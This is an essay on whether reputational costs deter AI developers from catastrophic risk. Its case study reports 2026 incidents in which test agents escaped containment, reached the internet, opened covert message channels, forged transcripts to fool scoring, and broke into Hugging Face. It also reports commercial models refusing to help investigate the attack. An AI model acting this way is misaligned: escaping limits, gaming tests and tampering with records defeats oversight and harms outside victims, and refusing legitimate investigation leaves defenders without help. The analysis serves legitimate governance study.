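In the online appendix, Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the share of operators leaving the industry by 5 to 6 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28% left in the first year, up from 17% the year before, while 7% of the largest fifth left in each year. Small operators cut their output by about 5% when the requirement reached them. The number of unsealed wells that departing operators abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about 3, and the average rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, adds that the drillers with the worst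 environmental records left the industry and production moved to larger firms that followed the rules.

The bonds dealt with legal costs rather than reputation, and four fifths of the operators earned less than about $1 million a year, so they had little in common with a frontier developer. But the study shows that companies take more care once they can no longer escape a cost that comes later. It also supports the view that companies with more to lose behave better, since large operators had abandoned few wells even before the law.

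Large operators can instead sell their old wells to someone who won't pay to seal them. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years after a sale than similar wells that had not been sold. The gap was about 9 points for wells that large firms sold to small ones. Some sales have a legitimate purpose, because small firms with lower costs can keep an old well running longer. A frontier developer might similarly leave the riskiest uses of its models to small firms with little money and no reputation to protect.

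### What ten clean years prove

How much a clean record proves depends on how rare the disaster is. Suppose a careful firm has a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The careful firm has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careless one has about a 60% chance. An observer who began by thinking a firm equally likely to be careful or careless should, after ten clean years, put the probability that it is careful at

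0.904 / (0.904 + 0.599) ≈ 60%

The observer would need about 53 clean years to become 90% sure.

When disasters are rarer, a clean record is even weaker evidence. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% for the careful firm and 1% for the careless one, their chances of ten clean years are about 99% and 90%. After ten clean years, the observer would be only 52% sure that the firm is careful, and would need about 243 clean years to be 90% sure. A careful firm therefore gets almost no credit, since about nine out of ten careless firms would have the same record. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, since one in the first year would make the observer 91% sure that the firm was careless, but by then the harm would have happened.

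These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same from year to year. A frontier developer replaces its models often, and ten years without an incident from weaker models would be weak evidence about the risk from a new one that can do far more damage.

The company's managers may misread its record in the same way, concluding after several years without a disaster that the precautions they skipped were unnecessary. Trout reviews research finding that people tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to give them far too much weight, and to judge danger by how easily they can recall an example. He expects these errors to be worse in young industries led by optimistic founders, since older firms that have seen catastrophes in their industry tend to manage such risks better.

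### The most a company can lose

A company or person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. They will take only as much care as if the harm were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

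In Shavell's model, the best amount to spend on care, x, is the amount that minimises

x + p(x) × H

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and H is the harm. But an injurer whose assets y are less than H, and who cares only about average gains and losses, minimises x + p(x) × y instead. The same reasoning applies to reputation if y is everything a company is worth, including its expected profits.

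The catastrophe in the first section does $10 trillion of damage and costs the company $1 trillion. Suppose spending $100 million a year on safety keeps the yearly risk at 1%, and each doubling of that spending halves the risk. Society would then be best off if the company spent about $3.2 billion a year, which would cut the risk to about 0.03%. The company would spend only $1 billion a year and accept a risk of 0.1%, even if outsiders were certain to trace the catastrophe to it and react at once.

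The limit also affects which precautions a company chooses. Suppose better containment would reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion without making the catastrophe less likely. A company worth $1 trillion would be ruined either way, so the threat to its future profits gives it no reason to pay for better containment.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. The company would then avoid the penalty entirely by spending the full $3.2 billion, rather than just making it less likely. In this example, it would choose to do so if it were worth at least $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the harm. For reputation to work this way, customers would have to know how careful the company had been and stay with it after an accident that was not its fault.

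After the worst catastrophes, there may be no customers to take their business elsewhere, no newspapers to report the cause and no profits to lose. The prospect of a bad reputation would therefore give people at the company no extra reason to prevent such an event, though they would still have every reason to fear for their own lives and families.

Trout asks whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, and tests this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay. Many smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI might be able to raise the money, unless the disaster frightened its investors. Trout had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other pressures matter more.

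However, the test covers only disasters that insurers could pay for. No developer could pay for $10 trillion of damage, so all of them are judgment-proof for a catastrophe of that size. Trout also warns that governments increasingly see AI companies as essential to the economy and national security. If owners expect a rescue after a disaster, they have even less to lose. But he notes that a disaster might instead lead to harsh regulation, which would make a rescue less likely.

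Liability insurance could make companies pay for some of these losses sooner, through yearly premiums, but they won't buy enough of it by choice. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets would spend 70% of the premium to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Trout favours making insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not pay for the research. The limit on cover is a serious weakness because premiums would reflect only a small part of the expected harm. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million, while the expected harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe would be $10 billion a year.

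### When being first matters more than a good name

A very valuable company has more to lose, which should make it more careful. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 75 times its last annual revenue by Trout's estimate, and its value has risen much further since. Nearly all of that value comes from expected future profits, which a ruined reputation could destroy.

But if the value depends on being ahead of rivals, caution can destroy it too. Suppose almost everything a developer is worth depends on leading the market, and a delay for extra testing would lower its chance of leading by one percentage point. The delay then costs the developer, on average, 1% of the value of leading. If a catastrophe would wipe out that whole value, the delay is worthwhile for the developer only if it makes the catastrophe more than one percentage point less likely. This threshold stays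 the same however valuable leading is, because a higher value increases the expected losses from delay and from catastrophe by the same proportion. A higher value does give the developer more reason to buy precautions that cost money without slowing it down.

Trout believes that this race weakens care for catastrophic risks more than judgment-proofness does. Competition can encourage safety work that customers notice. For example, a developer that solved false answers would win business from its rivals. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such advantage. Developers also have to pay for much of it before they have anything to sell, and rivals can copy the results. If ten equal companies share a market, each can recover the cost from only a tenth of the sales.

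Competition can also make a good reputation less valuable. Trout cites studies in which reputation does less to keep products safe when there are more firms or their products are more alike. This fits Klein and Leffler's reasoning, because lower prices leave each competing firm with less future profit to protect.

A company that may not survive the next two years has even less reason to care about its reputation in ten years. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can go bankrupt either from poor profits or from the cost of an accident. The firm may take more care than is efficient if accidents are the main threat, but it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict if the main threat is poor profits. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat to most AI start-ups, because they lose money quickly and investors may abandon them if they stop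 growing.

As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites OpenAI's closure of its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. These examples date from 2025 or earlier. They suggest that companies gave safety too little attention, but they don't show whether the race was the reason, because managers who thought the risk was small might have done the same.

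Founders may care about their names for much longer than a hired manager would. Someone who expects to appear in history books has a reason to avoid causing a catastrophe even after selling every share, and that reason does not shrink by 5% a year. But several heads of AI companies say advanced AI will transform civilisation, and Trout infers that they see winning the race as deciding humanity's fate. A founder who believes that might take more risks to finish ahead of someone less trustworthy.

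Good intentions also don't prevent mistakes. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

### How long the four catastrophes would take

A large cyberattack by AI agents would probably have the shortest delay. It could do most of its damage within hours, and customers could start leaving the developer within days. But the delay starts with the careless choice, which might be a decision months earlier to release a model or give agents too much access, so the six months assumed in the first section is plausible. If the agents' code lay dormant in a power company's network for three years, the developer's incentive to prevent the attack would fall from about $800 million a year to about $460 million.

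The delay would probably be longer for a pathogen made with a model's help. Someone would have to get the help, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen, and investigators might then need years to discover which model was involved. Five years in total seems a reasonable guess. The delay could be much longer for an open-weight model, because people can keep using copies long after the developer has changed its managers or policies.

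Loss of control could happen within weeks of a careless decision if a newly trained system acted at once, or years later if the system hid what it was doing. A short delay would not necessarily strengthen deterrence, because if the system did irreversible damage in a few days, customers and investors might have no chance to punish anyone.

With slow social damage, the delay could easily be twenty years, much as it was for asbestos. By then, most of the managers responsible would have left, and some of the companies would no longer exist. At the rates in the table above, a manager today would treat a $1 billion loss twenty years away like a loss of about $4 million now, or half a million if the company might also fail. Investors could shorten the delay by reacting to early research on the damage, but only if they believed the company would eventually lose business over it.

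## What was seen, traced and lost in the AI agent break-ins of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much smaller version of the large cyberattack discussed in earlier sections, and its dates are well documented. It harmed an outside company rather than OpenAI's own users, which is the kind of harm that investors in other industries have punished least.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off to see the most they could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents escaped their closed test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged over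 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five datasets of customer content, all of which appeared to be connected with such tests.

### Who noticed first

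Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its security system, which uses a language model to pick out serious warnings from the daily noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said that it had told law enforcement.

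Many victims could not have done this. Even Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines, because the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. A hospital or a small business might have had neither an alert nor the means to investigate. The attack was highly visible partly because the agents happened to choose a victim that could detect and study it.

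Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell who was behind it. It wrote that it did not know which model had driven the agents, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. It did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. The public still had no developer to blame when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach on 20 July as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

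### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff who investigated linked the scanning to a hacking test and to the message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

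The agents' activity overloaded the software store, which failed on 4 July. The next day, investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave each other messages and a new route to the internet.

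In its report, OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or its importance when they dealt with the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

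The inequality in the first section treats a company as one person who knows everything its staff know. OpenAI's leaders would presumably have thought it worth stopping one test to avoid the publicity that followed. But the decision on 27 June fell to on-call staff, who may have seen only a test going wrong. A risk to a company's reputation can't influence a decision unless the people making it recognise that risk.

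### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack as a customer worried about its own data. Its report dates the contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems. Staff investigating the alert found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account in its records, along with a network name that belonged to OpenAI's software store. OpenAI announced its part in the attack the next day, under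 the mild title *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026).

The tracing depended on both companies' records, OpenAI's willingness to make contact, and some luck. The alert on 19 July came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. But Hugging Face already had the network name and could probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually.

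The agents' own records were not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete the transcripts of their actions because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small. These agents were trying to fool a test, but the same methods could mislead investigators after a more serious attack, when a separate log kept by the victim would be especially valuable.

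Outsiders therefore saw this harm and traced it quickly. If the careless choice was the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, the public learned who was responsible 24 days later. Even at the low discount factor of 0.8 a year used in the first section, a delay of 24 days removes only about 1.5% of the incentive to take care. But OpenAI could not have known that its agents would pick such a capable victim or leave such clear traces. Deterrence depends on the chance of exposure that a company expects when it makes its choices, and that chance may have been much lower than the outcome suggests.

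### Harms that took months to surface

Most of the other incidents became public more slowly. After the July attack, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity. It has to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Meanwhile, outside researchers were finding more cases from traces on public websites.

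| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from a closed test environment | 26 May | Around the same day, at least in part | 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference |
| Filled a disused German wiki with messages | Under way by June | Unclear, but possibly before the posts stopped | Early September | Outside researchers |
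| Entered the Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Unclear | By late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Entered a New South Wales government website | June | 29 September | 2 October | OpenAI |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

In New South Wales, the agents had accessed non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, states that OpenAI found the intrusion in late September and told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. The harm had stayed hidden from the public for at least three months, but OpenAI revealed it within days of finding it. The New South Wales site was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had notified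 since September.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' posts stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. If those visitors were OpenAI staff, the company knew about the posts before the public did. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described traces of the same group of agents elsewhere, including on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. A volunteer running such a small site has little chance of finding out whose agents are editing it.

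The difference between the two cases may come from the scrutiny OpenAI was under. It revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack when the victim already held much of the evidence, and by the time it found the New South Wales intrusion, journalists and governments were looking for more cases. When the wiki posts stopped, a company could still reasonably hope that nobody would connect it with them. This is only a guess about motives from a few cases, and OpenAI may have regarded the wiki posts as too minor to announce.

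In a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, only 27 of these incidents were public by then. If both numbers are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. No court has tested the claim, and losing control of an agent is not the same as the agent attacking an outsider.

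Reuters reports that the Hugging Face attack is still the most serious case OpenAI has found. In this small set, the worst incident was also the one outsiders saw soonest. This is encouraging for reputational deterrence because it suggests that severe attacks are more likely to be noticed. But the pattern could change as the review continues. A skilful theft of secrets might do more harm than the July attack and be much harder to find in 50 petabytes of records.

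### What outsiders learned about blame

Outsiders learned a lot about the agents from METR's investigation, but much less about the people in charge of them. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of its investigation and its plans for repairs, so METR did not check OpenAI's claims about those matters.

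METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It also disclosed that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its staff were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions. But any investigator who depends on a company's permission has a similar reason to be tactful, and the public can't easily tell how much this has affected a report.

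For most of 2026, a customer who wanted to know whether OpenAI had been careless or unlucky had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of its decisions. OpenAI was fairly candid about the missed alerts. The California complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), is much harsher. It alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

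### What OpenAI spent and gave up

OpenAI's first losses were in research. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test completely and cut off much of its research systems' internet access. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models most involved, although it found and stopped one more version six days later. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. OpenAI had never meant to sell that model, so it lost no sales directly, but it did lose what it would have learned from the research.

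Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of Reuters' reporting, relays one unnamed source's claim that OpenAI also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems to improving security in August. If true, this may have been among the larger costs, because those engineers would otherwise have been working on products that bring in money.

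OpenAI said publicly that reviewing the agents' records was costing more than $500,000 a day. Six months at that rate would cost about $90 million, which is a lot for an investigation but only 0.03% of the $300 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2025.

None of this is lost business, so whether it counts as a reputational penalty depends on the measure. The one that Karpoff and colleagues used for false accounts would include it. Unlike the charitable donations that some companies make after a data breach, better containment should make the next escape less likely.

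So far the improvement is uneven. The California complaint describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its internal models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to judge whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

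### What governments did

California subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it in November. The state claims that OpenAI broke the law on unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which under California law means something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

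The nuisance claim is the more interesting one for harm to outsiders because it does not require the victims to be OpenAI's customers or a catastrophe to have happened. If a court accepts it, the state could act on behalf of people who cannot put pressure on OpenAI by taking their business elsewhere.

How much OpenAI could lose is very uncertain. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations, one for each incident, and held both defendants responsible, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends on one day of its review. If the court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the penalties would total $5 billion. Giving up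 profits or accepting limits on training could cost more than either amount.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to its own users. They claim that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. By these counts, more states have sued over harm to OpenAI's users than over its agents' attacks on outsiders. This resembles how investors react more to harm to customers than to harm to third parties, but the comparison is weak because the alleged harms to users include deaths, while the agents mostly took data, and the lawsuits over users began earlier.

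### Three explanations

These costs do not show whether customers left OpenAI or stayed on worse terms. The year's events have at least three plausible explanations, with different implications for deterrence.

Customers may not have punished OpenAI for harming outsiders. OpenAI reports that the July attack didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so people who judge the company by its service had no new complaint. Customers worried about safety had no obviously better alternative. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the summer. If so, some of the damage fell on the whole industry's reputation rather than on OpenAI's alone. Some buyers may also have been impressed, since an agent that can break into another company's systems might also find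 the weaknesses in theirs.

Customers may also have punished OpenAI, with the growth of the market hiding the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's sales were growing by 8% a month before a scandal and by 6% a month afterwards. Five months later its sales would be up by 34%, and it could truthfully announce a record. Without the scandal they would have been up by 47%, so its sales would be about 9% lower than they would otherwise have been.

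A third possibility is that the pressure came from governments, staff or fear of a worse accident, and that customers hardly mattered. OpenAI's behaviour before and after the attack fits this fairly well. When agents took over its software store in early July, it fixed the faults it knew about and resumed testing within two days. After it learned that agents had broken into another company, it shut down a whole family of models. But the attack's publicity need not explain the change, because by 20 July the agents had also gained far more control over OpenAI's own systems, which would alarm any company even if nobody outside heard about it.

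California's lawsuit can't have caused the changes OpenAI made in July and August, although the company may have expected governments to react. Government pressure is easier to see in the agreements with outside evaluators. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under an accord with the White House, and ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues nearly the opposite, that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He also points out that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge, which followed a similar one from Anthropic, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made the pledge in public, so his own reputation is at stake if OpenAI doesn't keep it.

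The evidence on whether staff warnings led to action is mixed. Mediafax relays accounts from five people who said that employees' security concerns, such as wide access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools, had reached OpenAI's executives and board over several years. If the company moved large numbers of engineers to security only after the July attack, those warnings had not been enough by themselves. They may still have helped afterwards, because managers who already knew of weaknesses could act on them faster.

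### Comparisons that could separate them

Between Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July, the public knew that AI agents had attacked a company but not whose agents they were. This gap offers a useful test of how people reacted. If they lost trust in AI agents generally, use of every developer's products should have dipped from 16 July. If they blamed OpenAI, use of its products should have dipped relative to its rivals' from 21 July. Researchers would need daily figures, such as card payments or app downloads. The test would also miss large business customers, who often can't leave mid-contract.

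For those customers, researchers could track how businesses that buy from several developers divide their spending. If such businesses gave OpenAI half of their AI budgets before July and 45% six months later, while those budgets doubled, OpenAI's sales to them would rise by 80% even though its share of their spending fell by a tenth. A rival's better model could produce the same result, so researchers would need to compare the change with months in which a rival launched a model and OpenAI had no scandal. If customers had turned against all developers equally, OpenAI's share would stay the same, and the damage would be visible only in the total budgets.

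Researchers could test whether the victim's identity matters by comparing how customers reacted to the break-ins and to the reports of harm to ChatGPT's users. Since those harms differ in severity, an experiment would better isolate the effect of the victim's identity. Researchers could give business buyers the same account of a break-in, tell half that the victim was a customer and half that it was an outsider, and ask whether they would renew their contracts. Buyers may not act as they say they would in a survey, but the difference between the two groups would still be informative.

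California's complaint says OpenAI kept more than 50 incidents from the public. Comparing OpenAI's response to these with its response to public incidents of similar severity would help to separate fear of publicity from fear of the danger itself. If OpenAI responded as quickly and thoroughly to both, publicity probably mattered little, and concern about a worse accident would explain more of its behaviour. If it delayed its response to the undisclosed incidents while it dealt with the ones in the news, reputation or the prospect of government action probably influenced its behaviour strongly. OpenAI holds the records needed for this comparison, though the lawsuit may bring some of them into court.

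## Whether small accidents can prevent large ones

OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a warning shot to the world. A warning shot is a real incident, much smaller than a catastrophe, that shows the catastrophe is possible. A catastrophe may be too rare and distant to deter a company, but small accidents happen more often and harm it immediately. If the same carelessness causes both, a company trying to avoid small accidents might also prevent a catastrophe.

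### What a small accident has to do

A small accident can make a company more careful by costing it business, or by teaching people something about a larger risk.

The cost of small accidents helps to prevent a catastrophe only if the same precaution prevents both. In the invented catastrophe from the first section, concern for its reputation made the company willing to spend about $147 million a year on prevention. Suppose poor containment of its agents also adds a 20% chance each year of a small break-in, which would cost the company $1 billion in future profit. Avoiding the break-in is worth $200 million a year, so better containment is now worth $347 million a year. But if a cheap filter would stop the small break-ins and do nothing about the catastrophe, the company can buy the filter, and better containment is again worth only $147 million a year to it.

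People also have to blame something the company can correct. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, a summary by a career-advice charity, describes how about a third of the tasks in OpenAI's hacking test were accidentally impossible, and OpenAI had trained its agents to keep trying anyway. OpenAI could fix the faulty tasks quickly, but if the training was to blame, the repair is much harder, and other agents trained the same way probably have the same fault.

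To prevent a catastrophe, a small accident also has to come first. That happens about 98% of the time if small accidents are fifty times as likely as catastrophes, but only half the time if the two are equally likely. People also have to see the accident to learn from it. Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the world will get another warning this clear. The agents in that attack made little effort to hide from people. She expects that later ones could hide their actions better, and that companies could play down what they find.

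### How much one incident should change an estimate

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has poor control of its agents. A developer with poor control has a 50% chance each year of an accident like the Hugging Face attack, and one with good control has a 5% chance. After such an accident, the probability that control is poor is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

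How much this should change the observer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe depends on what causes catastrophes. The table shows the yearly risk under two assumptions.

| | Risk with poor control | Risk with good control | Estimate before the accident | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control causes most catastrophes | 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 0.531% |
| Most catastrophes have other causes | 0.12% | 0.108% | 0.109% | 0.114% |

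The observer's estimate rises almost fivefold if poor control causes most catastrophes but hardly moves if other causes dominate, even though the accident is the same and the observer is just as sure that control is poor. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an accident and still disagree about how much it should worry them. An observer who thinks the two assumptions equally likely should roughly triple their estimate, to 0.32%.

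A break-in by AI agents reveals most about the risk of a large cyberattack by agents, because agents that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital. It also reveals a good deal about loss of control, because the agents ignored limits their developer had set. It reveals little about whether someone could use a chatbot to help make a pathogen, and almost nothing about slow social damage.

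The lack of serious harm is weaker evidence of a small danger than it seems. Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the mild outcome as a sign that the danger is small. He compares this to concluding that a cancer is slight because its first symptom is a slight cough. Suppose that 99% of agent break-ins do little damage if the danger is small, and 90% if it is large. An observer who starts out thinking a small danger and a large one equally likely should raise the probability that the danger is small from 50% to only about 52% after one mild break-in.

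### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation reached the public.

A similar near miss had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

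The 1979 accident was much harder to ignore. Trout describes a backlash from the public and regulators that badly hurt the whole industry's profits and slowed its growth. Plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one careless operator could ruin them all. Joseph Rees later used the phrase as the title of his history of the period.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent each other's accidents, but also to keep each other's failings quiet. At first it led some companies to hide problems. When one plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging facts about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

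The owners also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, does research, collects good practices and grades operators. It relies mostly on peer pressure, because no executive wants to run the plant that endangers everyone else's.

Insurance also gave operators a financial reason to be careful. After the accident the industry set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a policy, and INPO's inspections now affect the premium, so a careless operator can pay more every year even if it never has an accident. An older insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, had covered operators against claims from outsiders before 1979, so insurance alone had not prevented the accident. Trout thinks American Nuclear Insurers made real efforts to monitor its clients, but suspects that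 a mutual is better at making companies care about each other's risks.

INPO drew some of its power from the government. The federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence, and INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damning information to the regulator. Trout also cites researchers who argue that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter rules.

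Trout considers the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and no US power reactor has melted down since. But federal rules also became stricter after the accident, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Its inspections also failed to catch corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

### What shared blame can do

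Collective reputation can deter a company even when nobody can trace a harm to it. In the first section's pathogen example, the company's incentive fell to about $15 million a year because outsiders had only a one-in-twenty chance of tracing the harm. Suppose instead that people learned an AI model had helped, but not whose model it was, and blamed the whole industry. If five equal developers shared the $1 trillion loss, each would lose $200 billion and have an incentive of about $59 million a year to prevent the harm.

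But each developer would ignore the four fifths of the loss that fell on its rivals, and would benefit from their precautions without paying for them. With fifty equal developers, each one's incentive would be only $6 million. Shared blame therefore works best in an industry that has few members, or whose members can inspect each other and punish the careless.

After an accident at one AI company, its competitors may gain customers if the public blames only that company, but they lose too if the public blames the whole industry. In the second case, they have a reason to help prevent the accident.

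A series of AI scandals could give a careful developer less reason to stay careful, through the mechanism in Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation. In that theory, outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by its group. Once the group has a bad name, a member gains less by behaving well, because outsiders will distrust that member anyway. The bad name can outlast the people who earned it, and newcomers inherit it.

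The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging than the nuclear industry's. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, US chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental practices. Michael Barnett and Andrew King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the programme began, apparently because the programme reassured investors. But King and Michael Lenox had found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it.

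A programme that reassures investors without making plants safer weakens deterrence, because it removes the shared loss that gave companies a reason to take care. Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, INPO inspects its members and can call on a regulator with the power to close them.

### Could AI developers police each other?

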